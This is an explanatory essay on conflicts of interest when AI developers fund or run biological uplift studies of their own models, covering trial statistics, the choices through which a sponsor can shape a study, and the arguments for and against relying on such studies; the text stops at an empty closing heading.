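# Conflicts of interest when AI developers study the biological risks of their own models

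## Biological uplift studies and the conflict of interest they raise

AI developers, the companies that train and sell the most capable AI models, test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish their results. The concern is that the models can now answer hard questions about laboratory biology, and much of that knowledge is useful for both vaccine research and weapons work. One direct test is an uplift study, in which some people attempt biology tasks with an AI model and others attempt the same tasks with only the internet. The difference between the two groups' results is called biological uplift.

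AI developers run many biological uplift studies themselves and pay outsiders to run others. They also earn their revenue from the models being tested, so finding that a model is dangerous could cost them money. Legislators, regulators and the public therefore have to decide how far to rely on evidence from developers with a stake in the results.

### What an uplift study measures

Most tests of a model's biological knowledge are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that the model answers without human participants. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) counted benchmarks as roughly 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A low benchmark score is reassuring, but a high one is ambiguous, because a model may answer correctly and still be of little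 use to a person who cannot frame the question, spot a mistake in the reply or keep a cell culture alive.

Uplift studies test models with human participants. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. Nearly all the studies they discussed were randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign participants to groups so that, on average, the groups differ only in their access to the model.

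Uplift studies usually summarize their results as a risk ratio, which is the success rate of people who have the model divided by the success rate of people who don't. (Statisticians use "risk" for the chance of any outcome, including success.) Suppose 200 people without laboratory training attempt a task, 100 with a model and the internet and 100 with the internet alone. If 12 people in the first group and 8 in the second succeed, the risk ratio is 12% divided by 8%, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that the people who had it did worse. The ratio doesn't show how common success was without the model. A rise from 8 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000 also gives 1.5, but it means 4 more successes per 10,000 people rather than 4 more per 100.

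Four extra successes in a hundred could easily be luck. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of many repetitions of the study, usually 95%. In the invented study, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from about 0.64 to 3.5, so the data are consistent with the model cutting people's success rate by about a third or more than tripling it. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 1.15 and 1.96, which excludes 1, the value for no effect.

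Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80% or 90%. If the true success rates are 12% and 8%, a study of 200 people has about a 15% chance of producing a statistically significant difference, and a study of 2,000 has about an 85% chance. A finding of "no significant difference" from a study with low power is therefore weak evidence that no difference exists. For example, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported a risk ratio of 0.79 from a laboratory trial with 153 participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, but the interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, and they later calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

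Blinding, a practice from medicine, protects such results from bias by the people who produce them. It means keeping someone from knowing which participants are in which group. Drug trials blind patients with a dummy pill. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that a chatbot has no equivalent, so participants know whether they have one, and their expectations of AI may change how hard or how confidently they work. Researchers can still blind the people who grade and analyse the results. Hong and colleagues did so by mixing coded samples from both groups before anyone assessed them.

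Preregistration means publicly filing a study's hypotheses and outcome measures before collecting data. Researchers can still change these afterwards, but outsiders can spot the changes by comparing the paper with the filing. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, lists registration near the top, next to the analysis plan, data sharing, funding and conflicts of interest.

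### What depends on the result

Several developers have adopted safety policies that promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. One threshold might be the ability to give significant help to a person with a basic technical background who wants to make a biological weapon. Before releasing a model, the developer tests it for that ability with benchmarks, expert probing and sometimes an uplift study. Its staff then judge whether the evidence shows that the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company has to add the safeguards or hold the model back.

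A developer's financial incentive to run a good uplift study depends on what its safety policy requires when the evidence is unclear. In 2025 Anthropic switched on its "AI Safety Level 3" protections for the model Claude Opus 4 without having shown that the model crossed the threshold for them. Its stated reason, which Ho and Berg quote and largely endorse, was that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". If a policy requires safeguards unless the risk can be ruled out, an inconclusive study leads to more safeguards, so a developer that believes its model harmless has good reason to pay for a large, precise trial. If the policy requires safeguards only after uplift is proven, the developer does better with a weak trial or no trial, because an inconclusive result adds no safeguards.

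The developer usually sets the uplift threshold as well. Ho and Berg tried to interpret the threshold of 5 in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. The company measured total uplift as a multiple of an internet-only score of 25%, so reaching the threshold would require a score of 125%. If the score were a plain success rate, the ratio could not exceed 4, and no model could reach the threshold. Anthropic probably used a different kind of score, but readers could not check because the report did not give the range of possible scores.

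Safeguards cost developers money and lose them customers. Filters that block dangerous biology requests must run on ordinary traffic, and they turn away some legitimate biologists. Tighter security around the model slows the developer's own staff. Ho and Berg call such burdens "safety-related frictions" and argue that wanting to avoid them gives developers a motive to test too little or to underreport what they find. Release dates add to the pressure, because a bad result shortly before a launch means a delay while competitors sell. Good uplift studies are also slow. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks of daily laboratory sessions and published about six months after the last one.

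Governments have begun to rely on the same evidence. The European Union's AI Act, according to Paskov and colleagues, makes evaluations of frontier models mandatory, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require public reporting of safety evaluations. Where a legal duty rests on a developer's own assessment, any mistake in that assessment carries over into the regulation. Even a sound study may address a narrower question than the regulator's. One researcher Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people conflate how well users do with a model today and how well they would do after a few more years of practice, and the second is often what matters for a decision to release.

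### Conflict of interest, bias and appearances

Medical researchers have debated sponsored research for decades, and their definitions apply well to uplift studies. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report by the US Institute of Medicine, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. In an uplift study, the primary interest is a correct estimate of how much the model helps. The secondary interests include the developer's revenue, its release schedule and, for an outside research group, the next contract. The chapter also counts recognition and career advancement as secondary interests, so a biosecurity researcher who built a reputation on warnings about AI has one too. Policies focus on money mainly because it is easier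 to measure than other interests.

On this definition, a conflict of interest is a feature of the situation. It exists whether or not anyone gives way to it, so pointing it out is not an accusation. Bias is a property of the results. Bero (2018), in *Meta-research matters*, defines it as a systematic deviation from the truth in results or inferences, which can enter through the design, conduct or publication of research. Chance errors fall in either direction and shrink as the sample grows, but a bias pushes the same way every time, so a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more exact. A developer with a severe conflict can produce an unbiased study, and a researcher with no stake can produce a biased one by choosing a poor test.

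Readers cannot tell which way a developer's uplift estimate is biased, if at all, just from knowing that the developer paid for the study. The developer has an obvious commercial motive to find little uplift, but it might also gain from reporting danger, which could earn it a reputation for candour or lead to rules that burden smaller rivals more heavily.

Authorities disagree about how to treat the appearance of a conflict of interest. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says in *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* that perceived conflicts matter as much as actual ones, because both erode trust in science. The National Academies chapter objects to dividing conflicts into "actual" and "perceived" because the division suggests that no real conflict exists until someone's judgement has gone wrong, which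 may already be misconduct. The division also lets uninformed suspicion count as an accusation.

Much of this disagreement is about terminology, since both bodies want rules that protect the research and public confidence. For AI, the useful distinction is between actual bias, which can only be established by examining the work, and a perceived conflict, which is a stake that a reasonable outsider would expect to bias the work even if the work is sound. Limiting the definition to what a reasonable outsider would expect answers the Institute's second objection. Better methods can remove actual bias without removing the perceived conflict.

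The same chapter grades conflicts by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely when the stake is larger, the relationship is closer and the researcher has more discretion. Harm depends on what is at risk, how many people the result affects and whether anyone independent reviews the decisions. A developer's study of its own flagship model raises a serious conflict by nearly all of these criteria. The chapter adds that standard methods leave less room for improper influence, but uplift research has few standard methods so far. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described wide variation even in what the comparison group may use.

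### Where a sponsor can shape a study

A sponsor can influence any of the many small choices in a trial, most of which are defensible and many of which are invisible in the final paper. This is a greater concern than outright fabrication. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a 2007 guideline, lists study design, outcomes, statistical methods and selective publication among the things a conflict of interest can affect. The 2021 guideline *Strengthening the reporting of observational studies in epidemiology using mendelian randomisation (STROBE-MR)* adds the research question and the choice of investigators. Seven points deserve attention in an uplift study.

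A conflict of interest can first affect an uplift study through the choice of what to measure. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems on a screen and found them 4.16 times as accurate with models as without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Hong and colleagues had novices do hands-on laboratory work and estimated, in an analysis they added afterwards, a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with an interval that included no gain. The two teams used several of the same models. Their results don't contradict each other, because they measured different things, but a sponsor free to choose between the two kinds of study can largely determine the size of the result.

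Choosing a study's question includes choosing what to compare the model with. If a developer always compares its new model with its previous one, five releases that are each 1.2 times as helpful as the last would each look like a minor step, but together they would multiply uplift by about 2.5. One interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem.

Researchers can't enrol actual terrorists, so they recruit students or professionals as stand-ins, and the choice of stand-in affects the result. People who have hardly ever used a chatbot will get little out of one, and experienced virologists may succeed without help, which leaves no room for improvement. The number of participants matters just as much. *Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies* (Smith, 2005) lists ways in which drug companies get the results they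 want, including trials too small to show a difference from a competitor's drug. Small trials suit a developer hoping to avoid safeguards even better, because a drug company usually needs at least one trial that finds an effect, while the developer needs a trial that finds none, and a small sample makes that result easier to get.

The developer mostly controls which version of the model is studied and which safeguards are on. A study of the public product, which refuses many dangerous requests, estimates what a careless misuser could get from it. A study of the same model with the filters off, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, comes closer to estimating what a determined person could get by defeating them. If a developer supplies only the filtered version and reports low uplift, that result reflects the filter and the model together. The model can also change during a study. A cybersecurity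 researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse far more requests after an update and that the earlier snapshot was no longer available.

A study will find no difference between groups if its success criterion is so strict that hardly anyone meets it, or so lax that everyone does. Between those extremes, the result can depend on whether the study counts only finished work or also partial progress. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with models were no more likely to complete the core sequence, but a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. Blinding helps protect the choice of criterion from bias. The same team lowered the pass mark for one task after the laboratory work had ended, which would be suspect if the investigators had known who was in which group, but they were still blinded.

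Researchers also make less visible choices in the analysis, such as how to handle people who drop out. For the cell culture task, Hong and colleagues reported both a P value of 0.059, counting everyone they had enrolled, and one of 0.025, counting only those who had attended nearly all the sessions. (A P value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the model made no difference; by convention, results below 0.05 count as significant.) A team under pressure could have reported only the one its sponsor preferred, and few readers would have noticed without a registered plan to compare it with.

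The most direct way a company can skew the evidence is by choosing which studies to publish. It could run three trials, publish the two that found little uplift and withhold the third. In biology, it would have an unusually respectable reason for doing so, because a detailed account of what helped novices could also help someone dangerous. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were unlikely to be published at all, for proprietary or security reasons. Outsiders can seldom tell which kind of reason applies. The ICMJE advises authors against any agreement that limits their access to the data or their freedom to publish, but this advice suits drug trials better than studies of weapons-related skills.

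The last step is writing the conclusion, and the same result can be described accurately in ways that would make very different headlines. In the hypothetical study of 200 people, researchers could write "We found no significant uplift" or "Success was 50% more common with the model, and we could not exclude a tripling."

### Developer-run, developer-funded and government-run studies

Who runs the study determines how many of these choices a company controls. In a developer-run study, the developer designs, analyses and reports the work, with or without hired contractors, and so controls all seven. The results usually appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. These reports can lack detail. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said it was often hard to tell from them whether participants had a day or a week for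 the task.

In a developer-funded study, outsiders run the research and developers or their industry body pay for some or all of it. The sponsor may only provide money, or it may also approve the design, supply the model and read the draft before anyone else does, so the terms of the contract matter more than the label. Hong and colleagues, for example, took money from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, and from a second funder, Sentinel Bio. They consulted their funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. Each funder had one seat on the advisory board that authorised publication.

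In a government-run study, a public body designs the work and pays for it. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are the usual candidates, and Ho and Berg suggest that readers might trust such third parties more than developers. Public funding removes the commercial stake from the analysis and the wording, but it does much less to solve the problem of access. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that the field is unusual because the industry that might face regulation also generates and controls the data researchers need to study it. A government laboratory with no legal power to demand a model can test an unreleased version, or one with its filters off, only if the developer provides it. Ho and Berg noted in 2025 that third parties often may not have access to the newest models before release. Governments are not disinterested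 either. STROBE records cases of undue influence by governmental and non-profit sponsors, and a ministry that wants AI companies to invest in its country has reason to hope that a study finds little risk.

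## The case for using studies that developers fund

Defenders of developer-funded studies include OpenAI, Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum, and several outside researchers who have taken developers' money. Their first argument is about access, since a government laboratory needs a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. They also appeal to fairness, the credibility of unwelcome findings, and the shortage of money and time for this research.

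### Access to unreleased models

A study meant to inform a release decision needs access to the unreleased model, often with its safeguards off, which only the developer can provide. A regulator who ignored every study that a developer had supported would therefore be left mostly with studies of older models or models with their safeguards on.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) makes this case from the developer's side. The company gives outside testers early versions of its models, and biosafety testers have received them with and without safeguards. Some work is hard for outsiders even when they have the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it. The company asked outside experts to review this work instead of repeating it, because the infrastructure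 and expertise needed are "not commonly available outside of major AI labs".

Early access can help outside testers find flaws in a model's training. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in late 2026 for which the biosecurity nonprofit received several versions of an OpenAI model three weeks before its release. One version had its biological filters switched off, so only the model's training could make it refuse. It refused 2.1% of requests on a benchmark about evading the safety screening of DNA orders, whereas earlier models in the same condition had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request from the start, so a tester with only the public product would have missed the problem.

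This is a good argument for involving developers, but not for taking their money. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, accepts model access and free usage from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI but no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR has also tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without DeepSeek's involvement.

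Evaluators who refuse payment still depend on developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that outside evaluations typically happen when a company volunteers for them or commissions them, and that the company controls the terms either way. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that external evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The argument also depends on access remaining voluntary. A law could compel it, but the European Union's code of practice for these models calls only for "appropriate" access and, as Charnock and colleagues note, doesn't specify what that means.

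### Making the company that creates the risk pay

A developer collects the revenue from a model, while the harm from a biological attack would fall mostly on other people. If taxpayers or charities pay to measure that risk, they are subsidising the developer. Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it*, which is about legal liability, says that people and companies feel freer to create risks when they don't bear the costs. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies similar reasoning to evidence. It argues that developers should have to show that a model is safe, and that it should not be presumed safe until evaluators find a danger.

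Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large US companies pay their financial auditors. Their precedent is the German inspection body TÜV. After a steam boiler explosion at a brewery killed someone in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. OpenAI makes a more modest offer to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and promises that "No payment is ever contingent on the results".

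The principle covers who should pay, but not who should choose the researchers, approve the design or see the draft. For this reason, Koivula and Tlaie want a pooled fund to select and pay the assessors. OpenAI's promise covers payment for the current assessment, but an assessor may still worry whether the company will hire it again.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains why product testing, often cited as proof that manufacturers can safely pay for their own inspections, is a weaker comparison for AI. Manufacturers pay the American testing company UL, and this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt, so they want serious tests. Much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never agreed to it. A drug company that buys access to a model wants it to answer biology questions, and has little commercial reason to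 insist on a demanding uplift study.

### Findings against the developer's interest

Courts sometimes give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who made it, because people rarely volunteer damaging falsehoods about themselves. The same reasoning applies when a developer reports that its own model provides biological uplift. The finding could cost the developer money, so it has a strong reason to look for flaws in the evidence before publishing. If it publishes anyway, the evidence was probably hard to dismiss.

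The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* (2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model that the company considers safer, although AI companies hope their systems will speed up drug discovery. Anthropic made a similar admission in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said a user could try to synthesise something like COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

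A developer's bias toward reassurance can make its reassurances weaker evidence without weakening its alarms. Suppose a study raises an alarm in 80% of cases where a model gives serious uplift and in 5% of cases where it doesn't, so an alarm is 16 times as likely if the uplift is real. If the developer then rewrites half of all alarms as reassurance, whether or not they were correct, readers see alarms in 40% of the cases with serious uplift and 2.5% of the cases without it, which is still a ratio of 16.

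The rewriting makes reassuring reports lose most of their value as evidence. Under honest reporting, a reassuring report is 4.75 times as likely if the model is harmless as it is if the model gives serious uplift (95% against 20%). After the rewriting, it is only about 1.6 times as likely (97.5% against 60%). A reader who started at even odds should put the chance of serious uplift at 94% after an alarming report, with or without the rewriting. After a reassuring report, that reader should put it at 17% without the rewriting and 38% with it.

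So the argument doesn't support the reassuring result of the trial by Hong and colleagues, which the developers' industry body helped to fund. The result may well be correct, but it has to be judged by the trial's methods. The same is true of a developer's own risk judgements. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of Anthropic's chemical and biological assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, says that the assessment relied largely on subjective evidence and asks for independent verification of its key claims.

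Alarming statements deserve extra trust only if they harm the speaker's interests. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws against the use of AI to create bioweapons, and warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. Because the companies gave the warning together, it gave customers no reason to switch to a rival, and it also advertised how capable the products were. It is weaker evidence than Anthropic's decision to restrict its own best model. Admitting the safeguard flaw that SecureBio found also did OpenAI fairly little harm, since OpenAI had fixed it before launch and the report came out two weeks after.

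When outsiders write the report, a finding of danger still goes against the funder's interest. But it isn't an admission by them, and it may help a biosecurity group win attention and grants.

### Whether the studies would exist, and in time

Developers have said for years that too few people do this work. When Anthropic began paying outside groups to build safety tests in 2024, it said that demand for good evaluations exceeded supply, according to the French news report *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* lists work the industry has funded since then, including a virology benchmark of 322 questions, a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and part of the trial by Hong and colleagues.

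The recipients make the same point. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call SecureBio's licensing of its tests to several developers "a more durable model" for getting the tests used in real decisions. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the laboratory trial, says repeating such experiments will take "sustained commitment and resources to keep pace with AI progress".

Trials struggle to keep pace with new models. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in an essay for METR that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Active Site added two newer models, but participants got them only on days 28 and 35 of a 39-day study. The result was also soon out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*,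 reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, though newer models did better.

Some studies might not happen without developers' money, but there is little evidence that this is true in general. Two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, also supported the Active Site trial. SecureBio has a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and government contracts in the United States and Europe. Righetti says that the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of talent, especially people who can run the operations, and that cost is less of a barrier than people assume. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and he estimates that it took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work. Even with enough money, no one could assemble such a team in the few weeks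 before a release.

Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab suggests that governments can find substantial sums, although it will work on detecting outbreaks and developing treatments, not on uplift. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, a government announcement reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer, puts the public contribution at £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million more, in model credits, computing, technical support and access to their models, the last of which only they could provide.

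Developer funding doesn't solve the timing problem either. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after getting access, but it used benchmarks and expert probing, which are much quicker than teaching novices to work in a laboratory. Righetti proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year to check the faster tests that companies run at each release. This works only if a developer can still tighten the safeguards when a trial finds more risk than expected. It can do that for a model on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

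The argument also assumes that a biased study is better than none. That is doubtful when the study is small and has a reassuring headline, because a regulator could take it as settling the question.

### Conditions for using the studies

Regulators and readers have a stronger case for using a developer-funded study if the researchers controlled the design, disclosed enough for others to judge it, and were free to publish.

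Righetti asks for transparent methods and publicly registered predictions. Hong and colleagues registered their trial in advance, and their funders had no authority over its design. SecureBio took OpenAI's suggestions on how to bring out the model's full ability but kept control of its methods. Such help is legitimate, and a tester who refused it might underestimate the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that if a model's performance is still improving when testers run out of time or budget, they report the result as a lower bound. Otherwise, a low score from insufficient testing would look like evidence of safety.

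McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological benchmarks. Companies fell short of it in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three system cards and found that OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

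Disclosing funding helps more if someone acts on the disclosure. When the research organisation RAND had *AI Security Priorities* (2026) peer reviewed, it gave the reviewers the authors' full declaration of financial and institutional interests and asked them whether anything in the method could have favoured the conflicted parties. A journal or regulator could do the same for an uplift study with very little effort.

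Current practice falls furthest short on freedom to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) requires, at a minimum, that evaluators have full editorial control, disclose conflicts, have no significant commercial ties and receive no pay that depends on the outcome. Anthropic has endorsed much of this. Its own requirements for outside evaluators include freedom to publish and no financial dependence on the company, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. In October 2026 METR could publish its findings on Anthropic without a veto, but SecureBio, which was reviewing the company's work on biological risk, still needed approval, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI also reviews and approves its assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

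A clause requiring the company's approval to publish reduces the credibility of an alarming report least, because the company allowed its publication despite having a reason to block it. A reassuring report under the same clause is much harder to rely on, because readers can't tell whether the company would have allowed a different result to be published.

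## The case against relying on developer-funded studies

Critics of developer-funded studies mainly argue that a company can get misleading evidence from honest researchers by choosing the questions, the people who answer them and the results that the public sees. Few accuse anyone of inventing data. Scholars of auditing have developed this argument furthest, and they generally want more outside testing on better terms. Commentators have also raised doubts about particular evaluators. Some critics, including a biologist writing anonymously, suspect developers of exaggerating biological risk rather than hiding it.

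### Bias without fraud

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compare audits of algorithms with older kinds of audit in fields such as finance and health. They warn that a consultant hired by a company may call the work a third-party audit, even though the payment casts doubt on whether it is external. For example, they say Google dismissed researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its products. They also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. In both cases, outsiders saw less of the critical work, and neither company needed to falsify a result.

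Raji and colleagues also observe that internal auditors can drift towards problems that are easy to measure. In biology, that would mean favouring question benchmarks over months of laboratory work. This doesn't always help the company, though, because the easier tests can make a model look more dangerous. Novices have gained much more from models in on-screen tests than at the laboratory bench.

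A developer can also bias the evidence by choosing which researchers to rehire, even if none of them yields to pressure. Suppose a developer hires 100 honest research groups to test a series of dangerous models. Half use demanding methods that detect a dangerous model 60% of the time, and half use lenient methods that detect it 20% of the time. After each test, the developer rehires every group that found no danger and half of those that raised an alarm. After five rounds, demanding groups make up about 22% of those still under contract, down from 50%, and the share of tests that detect the danger has fallen from 40% to 29%, even though no group has changed its methods or altered a result.

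Developers often also decide what counts as passing a test. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told a 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to the Princeton technology blog Freedom to Tinker. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* says the companies also write the standards they grade themselves against, and calls those standards largely inadequate.

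Readers can't correct for these problems by studying the finished report more carefully. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) accepts that companies' self-evaluations are often sophisticated and open about their methods, but argues that no company can credibly judge its own product, however good its methods. This objection applies fully to studies that developers run themselves, but is weaker against studies they only fund, if the researchers controlled the design and could publish freely.

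### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Critics often cite financial auditing as a warning. Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after a large accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had collected about $27 million in consulting fees from Enron while approving its misleading accounts, according to Fortune's *How can we prevent another Enron or worse* (2012). Koivula and Tlaie say that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. About 20,000 people lost their jobs at Enron and 85,000 at Andersen, which collapsed soon afterwards, according to Marketplace's *Looking back at Enron's collapse, 25 years later* (2026).

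Andersen argued that its arrangement with Enron broke no rules on auditor independence, and Fortune's writers concluded that the rules were the problem. An AI evaluator's compliance with a weak conflict-of-interest policy is likewise little evidence of its independence. Andersen also had a valuable reputation to protect, but it still approved Enron's accounts. The staff assigned to Enron had reason to please the client, while the damage from a scandal fell on the whole firm.

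The failure of Enron's auditor is a single case, so it can't show how often paid auditors go wrong, and American companies still pay their own auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed the year after Enron went bankrupt, required strict internal financial controls, made chief executives certify the accounts and set heavy penalties for tampering with evidence. Enron is therefore a better argument for supervising evaluators and keeping them out of other business with the developer than for refusing the developer's money.

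In one respect, the problem is worse than the comparison suggests. Enron's false accounts were exposed when the company collapsed, but a false reassurance about biological uplift could go undetected for years. Few people attempt biological attacks, so a year without one is weak evidence about what the models can do.

### Suspicion in both directions

A developer that reports little uplift may avoid the cost of extra safeguards. One that reports a lot of uplift may also gain, because people may infer that a model able to help with a weapon could also help develop drugs. It could also benefit from regulation. If a law required filters on dangerous biology requests, a company that runs its models on its own servers could comply, but the maker of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, would struggle to because users could remove the filters.

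In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Wilcox (2026) accuses Anthropic of using fear to win rules that could handicap its competitors and cast suspicion on open-weight models. An anonymous biologist argues in a June 2026 guest post, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk on poor public evidence, and that governments may respond with rules that delay new treatments. If every new model had to carry the biology safeguards that Anthropic's Fable 5 had at release, the biologist says, users couldn't get answers about personal health problems or undergraduate coursework.

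If developers can gain from alarm, their alarming findings deserve less extra trust. The hypothetical developer described earlier rewrites half of its alarms as reassurance, but its alarms are still 16 times as likely when a model gives serious uplift as when it doesn't. If the developer also turns one in ten of its honest reassurances into alarms for publicity, that ratio falls below 4. A reader who started at even odds should then put the chance of serious uplift at 79% after an alarm, down from 94%. This small amount of exaggeration has a large effect because false alarms were rare before it.

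It's impossible to tell from incentives alone whether Anthropic exaggerates. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026) describes Anthropic's safety standards as a way to set itself apart from rivals, which gives its warnings commercial value. But the article also quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that filters against bioweapons requests account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. Warnings can also backfire. The anonymous biologist thinks Anthropic was partly responsible for the US export-control order that led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June.

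Critics can judge a developer-funded study more fairly if they ask, before seeing the result, which outcome would hurt the developer more. If they wait until afterward to decide what the developer wanted, they can dismiss any study, attributing reassuring findings to self-interest and alarming ones to a desire for publicity.

### The Cohere and Mistral review

Companies that doubt the biological risk also have an interest in the findings. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public evidence on whether AI could help someone carry out a biological attack. They concluded that the research was immature and often speculative, and that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. Three of the 13 authors worked at Cohere and one at Mistral AI, which both develop general-purpose models. The others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace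 Institute, a British research organisation.

The review listed four studies of language models. In the first, students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, but no comparison group worked with the internet alone. The research organisation RAND tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100, and neither found statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 models without giving the number of participants or statistical significance. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all three studies that had an internet comparison.

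Two of those three studies came from developers, so the review's sceptical conclusion rests partly on the kind of evidence that critics distrust. Peppin and colleagues state that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, although their table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. Non-significant results from studies this small can't rule out a sizeable effect.

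The review's recommendations suit companies like Cohere and Mistral. It favours focusing on models built for biology rather than on all general-purpose models, and it criticises rules based on how much computing power a developer used in training. Cohere's own safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), makes almost the same criticism of catastrophic-risk research, calling studies "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and concentrating instead on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

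This overlap doesn't make the review wrong. Nine of its authors worked for neither company, and Peppin and colleagues warn that dismissing the risk "would be irresponsible". They knew of no study that had tested whether better information led to success at later steps, such as laboratory work. The trial by Hong and colleagues has since filled part of that gap. The review's age is a bigger limitation than its authors' employers. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues posted a preprint in December 2024, and the uplift studies in the published version tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so its reassurance doesn't extend to models released in 2026.

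### What defenders reply

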